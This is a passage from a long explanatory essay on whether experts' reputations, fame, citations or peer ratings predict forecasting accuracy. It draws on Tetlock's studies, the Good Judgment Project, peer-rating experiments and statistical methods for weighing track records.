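Overconfidence is only one kind of error, and a listener can correct for it if it is consistent, as with the rain forecasts that Brier tabulated. Fame would be a worse sign if famous experts were also less able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Hedgehogs scored lower on this ability, called discrimination, as well as on calibration. Some of this probably applies to famous experts, but the correlation between fame and hedgehog thinking is modest.

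Some of the errors were too large for a small correction to fix. *The problem with punditry*, Tetlock's article about the study, reports that extreme optimists gave a 65% chance to rosy ten-year scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and extreme pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. If every forecast in each group had equaled the group's average, their Brier scores would be about 0.38 and 0.44, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Tetlock argues that such people stay on the air because a television producer would rather book someone who predicts the fall of the Saudi monarchy than someone who expects more of the same.

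The study may also have understated how well famous experts can forecast. Tetlock and colleagues say it was not designed to encourage the best possible performance. It offered no prizes and announced no winners, and a busy commentator could answer carelessly without embarrassment.

The relation between fame and accuracy may differ by field. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, compared the graded accuracy of 60 stock market commentators with the number of Google results for their names in July 2011. The correlation was −0.05. With only 60 people, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.30 to 0.21, so better-known commentators might be slightly less accurate, slightly more accurate or no different. Both this result and Tetlock's study count against the idea that the media pick out the best forecasters. That conclusion is safer than the claim that famous experts are worse forecasters.

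### Choosing forecasters by their scores

Tetlock's next large project, the Good Judgment Project, selected forecasters by their results rather than their reputation. He helped to lead it at the University of Pennsylvania, and from 2011 it competed against four other research teams in the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament. Volunteers gave probabilities for more than 200 questions, such as whether Chinese and Japanese forces would clash in the East China Sea, and the organisers used the Brier score to measure their accuracy. The project's best method of combining forecasts beat the simple average of its own control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%.

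Each year the project put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, in elite teams. Before the results came in, its leaders informally asked other experts whether this would work. Some expected the superforecasters to fall back towards the average because their earlier success had been luck, or to become conceited. Others expected them to keep winning. In the second year the project had five elite teams of 12. Tetlock and colleagues report that these forecasters showed no regression toward the mean, and that their averaged forecasts already beat the tournament sponsor's target for year four.

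Slate Star Codex's review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting* gives a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next, compared with 0.079 for stock analysts. If 0.65 is also the reliability of a year's score, a reputation that tracked skill perfectly could correlate at about 0.81 with the next year's results. So in geopolitical forecasting, at least in a tournament with many questions, differences in skill persist enough for a good reputation system to detect them.

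But skill alone can't explain why the superforecasters did not fall back toward the average at all. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If one year's scores correlate at 0.65 with the next year's, that group should average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean the following year, and only about 27% of them should make the top 2% again. According to Slate Star Codex, about 70% kept their status. Something apart from selection must have raised their scores, unless the rules for keeping the status were looser than those for earning it.

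The elite teams are the most likely cause. Superforecasters could share information with 11 other very good forecasters, and teammates' performance tends to rise or fall together. Being called superforecasters may also have made them work harder. Tetlock and colleagues raise this possibility and propose testing it by giving ordinary forecasters the same label. In their randomised comparisons, working in teams or prediction markets improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and training in avoiding common biases added about another 10%.

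*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 of the project's forecasts, made by 743 participants on 199 events over two years. Better forecasters had higher cognitive ability, knew more about politics and were more open-minded. Unlike a credential, a test of political knowledge measures what people know now.

Slate Star Codex also reports that superforecasters did about 30% better than professional CIA analysts who could use classified information. If so, the job title and security clearance mattered less for accuracy than selection by track record combined with training and teamwork. But this compares whole groups, so it doesn't show whether the analysts the agency most respected were better than their colleagues.

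### Life scientists rate one another

Tetlock mainly measured forecasters' standing among people outside their profession. Burgman and colleagues measured standing among peers, by having 123 life scientists and health professionals score one another from 0 to 10 before a test, at workshops in Australia and New Zealand in 2010. The participants' fields ranged from public health to frog ecology, and they included both novices and people with as much as 50 years of experience.

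People's ratings of themselves closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them, with an overall correlation of 0.85. The correlation ranged from 0.68 to 0.94 within single workshops, so the match did not come from one or two unusual groups. Number of publications, unlike years of experience, was significantly correlated with the ratings in only two workshops. Most people rated themselves slightly lower than their colleagues did.

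The participants then answered questions about facts they were unlikely to know exactly, taken from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulators' databases. For each quantity, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. Burgman and colleagues scored only the best guess. The group then saw and discussed everyone's answers, and each person answered again privately.

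To compare questions with different units, Burgman and colleagues rescaled each one so that the lowest value in the group was 0 and the highest was 1, counting the true answer as one of the values. A person's error on a question was then

|log₁₀[(1 + r) / (1 + x)]|,

where r is the rescaled answer and x the rescaled truth. The largest possible error is about 0.30. This stops one absurd answer from ruining a person's average, but it has a cost. Suppose the truth is 50 and the group's answers run from 40 to 1,000. Someone who says 200 is wrong by a factor of four and yet has an error of only 0.06, while answers of 40 and 60 are almost indistinguishable from a perfect one. A single wild guess can therefore make a question nearly useless for telling the other participants apart.

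The paper correlates experts' ratings with their errors, so its correlations are negative when the more highly rated experts were more accurate. The table reverses the signs, so these correlations appear as positive numbers.

| Workshop | People | Questions | Correlation before discussion | Correlation after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine, Melbourne | 21 | 10 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
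| Biosecurity, Christchurch | 24 | 10 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 8 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | 6 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Average, weighted by number of people | 117 | | 0.18 | 0.18 |

None of the 12 correlations in the individual workshops is statistically significant, but in groups this small the threshold is a correlation of about 0.40 to 0.55. The correlation of 0.44 in the risk analysis workshop was just short of significance.

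Burgman and colleagues did not pool the workshops. The averages in the bottom row are newly calculated from their figures, each with a standard error of about 0.10, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from just below zero to about 0.37. The two averages don't independently confirm each other, because the same people answered the same questions twice. The correlations before discussion differed between workshops by no more than chance could easily produce, so there is little reason to think reputation tracked competence among weed ecologists but not frog ecologists.

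If the true correlation on tests like these were 0.18, there would be about a one in two chance that none of six workshops of these sizes found a significant correlation in the first round. At 0.30, the chance would still be about one in five. The data therefore fit a weak positive relation at least as well as they fit no relation. They make a strong relation between ratings and scores on this test unlikely, but the test has so few questions that its scores are a noisy measure of what people know.

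Burgman and colleagues also compared the best-regarded person in each workshop with the group's average answer after discussion. The average did about as well or better, except in the risk analysis workshop, where the best-regarded person came second overall and slightly beat it. This result supports using the average when the whole group can be consulted, but it is weaker evidence against reputation, because an average usually beats most of the individuals in it, including many good ones. The comparison also used the best-regarded person's answers from before the discussion, and discussion improved accuracy in every workshop.

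### Professors, citations and a button-pressing experiment

DellaVigna and Pope (2016) ran a larger test in economics, described in *Predicting Experimental Results*. They paid nearly 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. Each worker saw one of 18 incentives, such as a bonus, a donation to charity or a comparison with other people. They showed forecasters the average scores for three incentives and asked them to predict the other 15. They invited 314 academics, mostly behavioural economists and psychologists, and 208 gave complete forecasts.

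The average of the 208 academics' forecasts missed the true score by about 5%, while the typical academic missed it by about 8%. The average was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics. Averaging the forecasts of any five academics gave most of this improvement, reducing the typical error from 169 points to 114, compared with 93 for all 208.

Academics of higher standing were not more accurate. Assistant professors had smaller errors than associate and full professors, and PhD students did about as well as assistant professors. When DellaVigna and Pope divided the academics into thirds by citations, the least-cited third was the most accurate. The association between more citations and larger errors was statistically significant on its own. When they also accounted for rank and field, it stayed about the same size but was no longer significant, so the evidence that eminent academics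 are worse forecasters is weak.

Having written a paper on a particular incentive didn't help either. The data rule out an improvement of more than 8 points, or about 5% of the typical error.

DellaVigna and Pope found that highly cited and senior academics did not seem to take the survey faster or less carefully, so haste probably doesn't explain the result. Noise is also a less likely explanation here than it was for the result from the workshops. Academics who were 100 points more accurate on one simple incentive were about 9 points more accurate on each of the others. If the spread of errors is about the same for each incentive, that implies a reliability of roughly 0.09 for one forecast and 0.6 for the average of 15. The correlation between average accuracy and citations could then be at most about 0.77, which is high enough for a strong link to show up clearly among 208 people.

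DellaVigna and Pope asked the academics to predict how accurate various groups would be, including the 15 most-cited participants. The academics expected highly cited colleagues to be significantly more accurate and PhD students to be less accurate. Both expectations were wrong. These beliefs were about groups rather than named people, but someone who held them would probably nominate the wrong colleagues.

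How much the academics' training helped depends on the measure. Judged by the size of their errors, the 158 undergraduates were somewhat less accurate than the academics, the 160 MBA students significantly less, and the 762 online workers much less. But all these groups were about equally good at ranking the incentives, with a typical rank correlation of 0.4 between one person's forecasts and the results. When each group's forecasts were averaged, the correlation was 0.95 for the online workers, 0.83 for the academics and 0.71 for the MBA students. The online workers had guessed too low overall, which made their errors larger but did not affect their ranking.

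Predicting how hard people press keys is very different from predicting wars. DellaVigna and Pope also invited only academics with some connection to at least one of the two researchers. Almost all of those invited had been involved in specialist conferences, so the study can't show whether eminence separates good academics from poor ones in the profession at large.

### Peer votes in geopolitics

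Tetlock's study and DellaVigna and Pope's both suggest that expertise distinguishes specialists from novices better than it distinguishes specialists from one another. Tetlock's experts beat undergraduates, and DellaVigna and Pope's academics made smaller errors than MBA students and online workers. Within the expert groups, credentials and rank made little difference. Yet experts use those signs to judge one another. The life scientists gave higher scores to colleagues with long careers, and the economists expected more of colleagues with many citations. Neither group had seen how accurate their colleagues' past forecasts were.

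A vote among political forecasters might still work. Tetlock measured media fame, the Good Judgment Project selected people on their scores, and the other two studies didn't involve geopolitics. None of them asked political forecasters to name their best colleagues and then scored everyone on later questions. Members of a forecasting team read one another's reasoning for months and see many of the answers, so they have far more to judge by than someone who has heard a one-minute introduction. *Forecasting Tournaments* doesn't report what teammates thought of one another.

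A tournament could easily collect such votes by asking each member to rank their teammates before a new season. It would need about 200 forecasters to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between the votes and the new season's scores. The votes would also have to predict those scores better than last season's scores do, because otherwise the voters might only be copying a leaderboard.

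## Why reputation follows accuracy in some settings and not in others

Clients' votes for stock analysts predict later accuracy a little, and surgeons' ratings of one another's videos sometimes predict patients' results well. Lists of the best heart surgeons and the most prestigious law firms showed no sign of predicting results. Someone who trusts an expert's reputation relies on four premises, usually without spelling them out:

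1. The people who award the reputation can see how well the expert performs.
2. They reward accuracy (or good results, in professions that don't issue forecasts) and not something else.
3. Performance is stable enough for past work to be a guide to future work.
4. They form their opinions independently, so many endorsements are better evidence than one.

If all four premises hold, experts with better reputations should do better later. Each premise can also hold partly. The formula v√R gives how well reputation predicts later results, where v is how closely reputation tracks skill and R is the reliability of the results. The first, second and fourth premises affect v, and the third affects R.

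### Seeing how well the expert performs

Kahneman had studied how often confident professionals are wrong, and Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose snap judgments were often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition: the environment must contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had enough practice to learn them. Nurses in newborn intensive care units could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, because infected babies show early signs and the nurses had seen many cases. A trader has much less to learn from, because a share price would already reflect any public information that could reliably predict it.

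The psychologist James Shanteau's *Competence in experts* (1992) argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds of task. By Kahneman and Klein's account, the review found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and grain inspectors, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Experts did better when outcomes were predictable, feedback was good and the thing they were judging didn't change while they judged it.

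Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both the list of professions whose experts perform well and the list of those whose experts perform poorly. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing fraud. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are uneven in this way, so a reputation earned on one task can mislead people about another. Geopolitics is also too broad a category. Kahneman and Klein took Tetlock's early results as a sign that long-term political forecasting is impossible, but the later tournaments found lasting differences in skill on questions that organisers could score within a few years.

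People can learn whatever pattern there is even in a noisy field. *Determinants of linear judgment*, a meta-analysis of 259 task environments from 78 papers, found that people can reach similar levels of cognitive performance in noisy and predictable settings. Experts in a noisy field will still be wrong more often, and outsiders will find it harder to tell which of them has learned the most.

These conditions explain how experts become skilled, but not whether other people can see that skill. Sometimes the same feedback helps experts improve and shows others how good they are. A weather forecaster and the audience both know by the next evening whether it rained. A surgeon learns which patients had complications, but a doctor across town who nominates that surgeon usually doesn't.

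Reputation has a good chance of tracking skill in fire crews, because they watch one another work. Researchers who study fire commanders usually rely on colleagues to say who the experts are. Colleagues typically say that a fire would not have spread as far if a certain captain had been in charge. Kahneman and Klein think such opinions can separate very good commanders from mediocre ones with equal experience. But if researchers use colleagues' opinions to define who is an expert, they can't then use those experts as evidence that colleagues judge well.

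Visible results can also mislead people when the forecaster causes the outcomes he predicts. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was infecting them. A colleague who counted his correct predictions would have thought him a brilliant diagnostician.

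Feedback is also slower for some forecasts than for others. The economist Marco Del Negro studied the Philadelphia Fed's survey of professional forecasters from 1982 to 2022, according to Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024). When looking less than a year ahead, forecasters allowed for more uncertainty about growth and inflation than they needed to. They became more overconfident at longer horizons. One would expect this if people learn from quick feedback, although the distant future is also harder to predict.

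### The novice's problem

Goldman's novice, who must choose between two experts who contradict each other, is in the worst position to see how well experts perform. The novice could watch them debate. Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every objection and the other can't, this is some evidence of greater expertise, even to a listener who can't follow the technical points. A quick, smooth reply is weaker evidence, because coaching can produce it. The novice can also ask who pays the experts. Goldman cites a comparison of economic studies of cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

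Goldman considers track records the most promising way for novices to judge experts. Once novices have confirmed that a few experts are usually right, they can reasonably give some trust to people those experts trained or recommend. This is probably the best argument for peer nomination, but it also assumes that people who are good at a job can tell who else is good at it, which is doubtful if they never see the others work.

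The philosopher Neil Levy replies in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that judging a track record often takes expertise too. If your new brakes work, you know your mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Levy adds that by the time outsiders can easily read a record, the dispute is usually over. In disputes that last, each side has its own account of who has been right. He thinks people mostly use Goldman's criteria to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones, which works well only if they started with good sources.

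This objection is weaker for client votes, because fund managers aren't novices and can look up whether an analyst's earnings forecasts were right. Patients choosing a surgeon are much closer to Goldman's novice.

### Confidence and credibility

Even people who can assess forecasters' accuracy may care more about something else. Fund managers rank accuracy near the bottom of their criteria for analysts, and the Vault survey collects young lawyers' views on prestige. When people want accuracy but can't assess it, they may judge forecasters by how confident they seem.

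*A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (Anderson, Brion and colleagues, 2012) reports six studies of whether overconfidence raises a person's standing in a group. Medical Xpress (2012) describes one with 242 MBA students who worked in project teams. The students marked the historical names, events and books they recognised on a list. Some items, such as "Queen Shaddock", were invented, so students who marked them were claiming knowledge they could not have. At the end of the semester, the students who had marked the most invented items had the highest status in their teams.

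That study alone can't show that overconfidence caused the status, since status may instead make people overconfident. But Anderson and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments, and found that overconfident people behaved in ways that made them look competent.

A forecaster's confidence is an unreliable guide to their accuracy. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence depends more on whether the evidence fits into a consistent story than on how good the evidence is. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

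Sounding confident can make experts more credible at first but less credible once their errors are exposed. In experiments by Tenney and colleagues (2007), people judging witnesses initially believed the more confident one. But an error did more damage to a witness who had been sure of the mistaken testimony, and afterwards the less confident witness could seem more credible. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, similarly found that accurate advisers gained from sounding confident, while advisers who were confident and wrong had little credibility.

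An adviser's error can hurt their reputation only if people learn about it. When feedback was unavailable or cost money, participants in the experiments by Sah and colleagues went back to trusting confident advisers whether or not they were accurate. They were also less interested in buying performance data on advisers who sounded more confident, whose records most needed checking.

Other evidence suggests that people don't always lose standing when their overconfidence is exposed. *When overconfidence is revealed to others* found that group members still viewed overconfident members positively after learning their actual ability. This finding and that of Sah and colleagues can both be right, because Sah and colleagues measured whether people believed an adviser, while status in a group also depends on whether members like someone or want them to lead.

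Even a client who sees the result learns slowly from single cases. Suppose two lawyers each tell their clients they have an 80% chance of winning, but the true chance is 80% for the first lawyer's clients and 60% for the second's. The first loses one case in five and the second two in five, so a single loss only doubles the odds that the client has hired the overconfident lawyer, and a win reduces those odds by a quarter. Most clients go to court too rarely to learn which kind of lawyer they have. Television audiences see more forecasts from the same commentator, but they have to remember them to judge the commentator's accuracy.

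### Bold calls and luck

Even people who watch experts closely and care only about accuracy will learn little if performance doesn't repeat. Stock analysts' accuracy barely repeats from year to year, while that of forecasters in the geopolitical tournament repeated strongly. People also remember some forecasts better than others. A correct prediction of a crash that nobody else saw coming can make a career, even though it may be a sign of bad judgment.

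*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) makes this argument with a mathematical model, two lab experiments and economists' forecasts of interest rates and inflation from *The Wall Street Journal*. In the *Journal* data, the forecaster who correctly predicted the most unusual outcomes (six) had the worst overall accuracy. This person's forecasts missed by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the others (Denrell, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, 2013).

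In an invented example, two forecasters estimate the chance of a market crash in each of 40 quarters, and a crash comes in four of them. The bold forecaster has no skill, and says 80% in 20 quarters and 5% in the other 20, with two crashes in each group. The careful forecaster has a little skill, and says 20% in ten quarters, which contain two of the crashes, and 5% in the other 30, which contain the remaining two.

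| | Bold forecaster | Careful forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes given a chance above 50% | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| False alarms above 50% | 18 | 0 |
| Brier score over all 40 quarters (lower is better) | 0.336 | 0.087 |
| Brier score over the four crash quarters only | 0.471 | 0.771 |

Judging forecasters only by the disasters that happened rewards constant predictions of disaster. A careful forecaster is far more accurate overall than one who always predicts disaster, but looks worse to anyone who remembers only the crashes. If 50 forecasters tossed a coin each quarter to decide whether to warn of a crash, and four crashes occurred, about three forecasters would have warned of all four.

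NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that, in Denrell and Fang's account, people who make extreme forecasts tend to overreact to the signals they see, so they needn't be guessing at random. Suppose two forecasters watch the same indicator, and half of its variation is noise. The best forecast then moves only half as far from the average as the indicator does. Someone who takes the indicator at face value will have a typical error about 41% larger, assuming bell-shaped variation. But when the outcome is 2.5 standard deviations above average, that person has a 69% chance of having predicted at least 2 standard deviations above average, compared with 7% for the better forecaster.

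The *Journal* data are weaker than the theory. Daily Speculations, a blog by market traders, objected that the data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005. Over three years, a few interest-rate surprises could determine which forecasters look good. The 41.5% figure also describes only one person.

Denrell also overstates the evidence in saying that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all". Among forecasters who make equally bold predictions, those who turn out right are somewhat more likely to be skilled than those who turn out wrong. This doesn't show how successful bold forecasters compare with all the cautious ones, who may have had good reasons not to make the prediction.

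Even a long record may not show which forecaster is better. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' errors on numerical estimates seem to have very fat tails, meaning that enormous misses are much more common than under a bell curve. In simulations with such errors, averages may never stabilize, because new huge misses keep shifting them. This problem applies to forecasts of a single number, such as next year's oil price. It matters less for probability forecasts, because the worst possible Brier score on one question is 1.

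### Copying and cumulative advantage

Averaging more people's opinions of an expert should cancel more of their individual mistakes, but not the mistakes they share. Suppose experts differ in skill with a variance of 1 and each voter's opinion of an expert includes an error with a variance of 3. One voter's opinions then correlate with skill at 0.5. If the errors are independent, the average of 100 voters correlates at 0.99. If a third of the error variance is common to all voters, perhaps because they have all heard that a certain hospital is excellent, the correlation is only 0.70, and adding a thousand voters hardly raises it.

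Copying is one source of shared mistakes. In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle about copied endorsements isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail because followers choose whom to follow. If a doctor copies a colleague's nominations because that colleague's past referrals turned out well, the copying is some evidence of the colleague's good judgment. But copying adds almost no evidence if doctors copy whoever is already famous.

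When people favor experts who are already well known, small early differences in reputation can grow into large ones, a process called cumulative advantage. Suppose two equally good surgeons start with one nomination each, and each of the next 100 doctors nominates one of them with a probability equal to that surgeon's share of the nominations so far. About half the time, one surgeon will get at least 75 of the 100 new nominations. If the doctors tossed coins instead, a split that lopsided would happen less than once in a million times. An outsider who saw a vote of 80 to 20 would naturally conclude that one surgeon was much better.

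Luck can also affect later performance. Denrell notes that a firm that has one lucky year starts the next with an advantage. *Good Night, and Good Luck*, a review of research on luck, describes how randomness in structured environments can produce systematic patterns. An award can bring an expert better assistants or easier access to information, which improves later results without any change in skill. The comparisons of stock analysts who narrowly won or missed a title found signs of both effects, since narrow winners were more likely to win again and Chinese finalists got stronger teams.

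### Herding and exaggeration

Knowing that people are judging them can change what experts say. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) modelled investment managers who care about looking smart. In their model, smart managers tend to see the same true signals, while the others see noise. A manager who disagrees with an earlier one therefore looks less likely to be smart, whereas managers who are wrong together can blame bad luck. So a manager may copy the earlier decision even when their own information favours a different one. If forecasters do this, outsiders hear the same opinion from all of them and can't tell who knows more.

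Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that reputation can also push forecasts apart. In their analysis of professional forecasting, experts who want to seem well informed stay close to what people already expect, while experts who compete for a prize exaggerate. Suppose 19 forecasters say inflation will be 2%, and a twentieth thinks there is a 70% chance of 2% and a 30% chance of 4%. If the winners share the prize equally, the last forecaster can expect 3.5% of it (0.7 / 20) by saying 2%. Saying 4% raises the expected share to 30%, more than eight times as much, even though the forecaster thinks 4% is less likely.

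Whether real forecasters behave like this may depend on how secure they are. Houck's *Evaluating the Rationality of the Forecasts of The Wall Street Journal's Panel* describes a 2002 study by Lamont, which found that economists often moved further from the consensus as they became older and more established. Wall Street analysts also became bolder after being named stars. A young forecaster may lose a job over a lone wrong forecast that a famous one could survive.

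Forecasters' incentives affect how to read Denrell and Fang's result. Denrell says they chose the *Wall Street Journal*'s forecasts because the economists had no incentive to be optimistic. But *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004), which uses the same panel, starts from research suggesting that forecasters may gain from being more extreme than accuracy warrants. Some of the bold forecasters may therefore have had sound judgment and wanted publicity. Their published forecasts would be as inaccurate as those of bold forecasters with poor judgment, but they might give better advice in private.

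### What clients may know that scores leave out

People who deal with an expert for years may know things that no score captures. An analyst's yearly score records only how a few forecasts turned out. A client who phones the analyst every week hears the reasoning behind those forecasts, and can notice when the analyst changes their mind or admits ignorance. The client has many more observations, so chance may affect the client's opinion less than it affects the score.

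This may be why star analysts' buy recommendations beat those of nonstars with similar public records, and why client votes picked out slightly better forecasters than a single year's accuracy scores did.

Scores can also leave out good work. If a surgeon talks a patient out of a needless operation, there is no operation to count. A law firm that settles a weak case cheaply may never appear in a data set of judgments. Colleagues and clients may know about work like this.

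The prospect of losing trust can also keep experts honest. Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, ran an experiment in which a leader knew how profitable an investment was likely to be and could recommend it to followers. Investing was good for the leader more often than for the followers, so the leader was tempted to recommend it too often. Leaders sometimes chose not to recommend investments that might have made them money, to keep their credibility.

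High stakes alone don't seem to make reputation follow accuracy. Doctors who nominate heart surgeons know that patients' lives depend on good surgery, yet their nominations didn't identify surgeons with lower death rates. Fund managers can lose money by following bad advice, but not by voting for a bad analyst, so they can use a vote to thank an analyst who arranged a useful meeting. The case for client votes is strongest where clients see the outcomes, deal with the expert often and lose something themselves if they choose badly.

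### How the fields compare

The table below compares the main findings with the four premises. The entries are rough judgments made after the results were known, so a good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. A better test would be to rate a new field on the premises before looking at its results. For example, weather forecasters can see one another's forecasts checked every day, so their nominations of the best colleagues ought to track accuracy well.

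The account fits doctors least well. Supervisors watch trainees for years, yet their ratings have a mixed record in predicting clinical results. The sleeve operation is also hard to explain, because it seems to meet the first, second and fourth premises. The account fits it only if serious problems are too rare for differences in skill to show up in the results.

| Kind of reputation | Can the judges see performance? | Do they reward it? | Does performance repeat? | Do they judge independently? | What researchers found | Does the account fit? |
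|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client votes for stock analysts | Mostly | Partly, but service matters more | Barely | Partly | Stars forecast earnings slightly better | Yes |
| Nominations of heart surgeons | Seldom | Partly, but training and position also count | Somewhat, over many cases | Doubtful | No advantage in patient survival | Yes |
| Anonymous ratings of gastric bypass videos | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Far fewer complications for top-rated surgeons | Yes |
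| Anonymous ratings of sleeve gastrectomy videos | Yes | Yes | Hard to tell, as serious problems are rare | Yes | No clear link with overall complications | Only if rarity hides the link |
| Supervisors' ratings of trainee doctors | They see the work but rarely the later outcomes | Partly | Unclear | No, committees decide together | Good at predicting patients' opinions, mixed on clinical results | Partly |
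| Vault's prestige ranking of law firms | Seldom | No, it asks about prestige | Somewhat | Doubtful | No better than guessing which elite firm wins | Yes |
| Fame of political experts | Seldom | No, the media want quotable people | Yes | Doubtful | More overconfidence, unclear link with accuracy | Yes |
| Life scientists' scores for one another | Seldom | They try to | Unknown, as the tests were short | They score privately but use the same cues | Weak and uncertain link | Too little data |

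## Signals that predict accuracy better than reputation

Someone choosing a forecaster can often get better evidence than reputation. They can look up the candidate's scores on past questions, set a test, or compare the candidate's answers with other people's before anyone knows the outcomes. These methods take more work than asking who is well regarded, so it helps to know how much they improve the choice.

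### What a better signal is worth

Suppose an organisation ranks its candidates by some signal and takes the top tenth. Their expected advantage in skill over the average candidate, in standard deviations, is

gain = i × r,

where r is the correlation between the signal and skill, and i is how far the chosen group stands above average on the signal. On a bell curve, the top tenth average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. A signal with a correlation of 0.1 therefore gains about 0.18 standard deviations of skill, and one with 0.5 gains about 0.88. Someone 0.18 above average ranks at about the 57th percentile, and someone 0.88 above it at about the 81st.

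The formula assumes that the pool is large, that everyone offered a post accepts, and that the signal and skill are normally distributed and linearly related. With ten candidates and one post, i falls to 1.54. If the signal mainly identifies bad candidates, choosing the top tenth gains less than the formula predicts, and the organisation would do better to use it to reject the bottom third.

Studies usually report a signal's correlation with later scores rather than with skill, so the formula gives the gain in standard deviations of those scores. Dividing by √R converts the gain to standard deviations of skill. If the correlation is 0.2 and the scores' reliability, R, is 0.25, the gain is 0.35 standard deviations in scores and 0.70 in skill.

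### Long and short track records

A short record contains a lot of luck, so the best estimate of a forecaster's skill lies between their own average and the group's. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage:

estimate = group average + [n / (n + k)] × (own average − group average).

Here n is the number of scored questions, and k is the number at which skill and luck contribute equally to the differences between forecasters. The fraction n / (n + k) is a rewritten form of the reliability from Adams's formula for doctors.

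In this invented example k is 30, and each forecaster's score is their average Brier advantage over other people on the same questions.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored questions | 10 | 200 |
| Average advantage so far | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| Weight on own record | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Estimated lasting advantage | 0.015 | 0.035 |

B is the better choice, even though A has the better record. If the standard deviation of skill across forecasters is 0.03, A still has about a one in four chance of being more skilled than B.

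The value of k has to come from data. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) randomly split the questions answered by each of 515 people from the Good Judgment Project into two halves. Accuracy on the two halves correlated at 0.74. With about 21 questions in each half, that implies a k of about 8. But they put the correlation between one season and the next at only about 0.45, which would imply a k of about 49 if people answered 40 questions a season. Other analyses of the same project, with different samples and scoring, gave 0.65 or 0.70 between seasons. An organisation choosing people for next year should probably shrink their records more than the random halves suggest.

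Luck matters less when two forecasters answer the same questions. If they state probabilities f and g and the outcome is o, the difference between their Brier scores is

(f − o)² − (g − o)² = (f − g)(f + g − 2o).

When two forecasters give similar forecasts, their average scores differ little, whatever the outcomes. According to *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), the difference between their average scores has a standard deviation of less than δ/√N, where δ is the typical gap between their forecasts and N is the number of questions. If their forecasts typically differ by 0.1, the standard deviation over 100 questions is less than 0.01, so a difference of more than 0.02 would be hard to attribute to luck.

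Measuring forecasters' accuracy can take a long time. The Good Judgment Project needed a season of about nine months and more than 100 questions to pick its superforecasters, and a forecast about 2050 can't be scored until then. An organisation can score people on short-range questions instead, but then it has to assume that their skill carries over to long-range ones.

The evidence suggests that experts' accuracy on one kind of question partly predicts their accuracy on other kinds. In Tetlock's study of political experts, as reported by Atanasov and Himmelstein, calibration on short-term questions correlated at 0.53 with calibration on long-term ones. Calibration inside an expert's specialty correlated at 0.39 with calibration outside it. The same correlations for discrimination were somewhat lower, at 0.44 and 0.31.

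A good record in one field doesn't guarantee an advantage over specialists in another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament of 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. On 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. General forecasting skill may have made up for the superforecasters' lack of specialist knowledge. Because the comparison is between groups, it provides little evidence about whether past scores would have identified the best forecasters within either one.

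Forecasters can also raise their rank without improving their judgment, possibly by choosing which questions to answer. In the Good Judgment Project data, people who answered more questions were somewhat less accurate (a correlation of 0.25), even though the scores allowed for question difficulty, perhaps because those who answered fewer kept to subjects they knew. The type of contest also matters. Rankings by prediction market winnings were less stable from one season to the next (correlations of 0.25 and 0.18) than rankings by Brier score (0.37 and 0.44).

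### Testing experts on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke's method for combining experts' judgments tests the experts on questions whose answers the organiser already knows or will soon learn, so their accuracy can be measured sooner. In the panels described in *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025), which average about 11 experts, each expert answers about 14 of these calibration questions from their own field, as well as the questions of interest. For each unknown quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which they should think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

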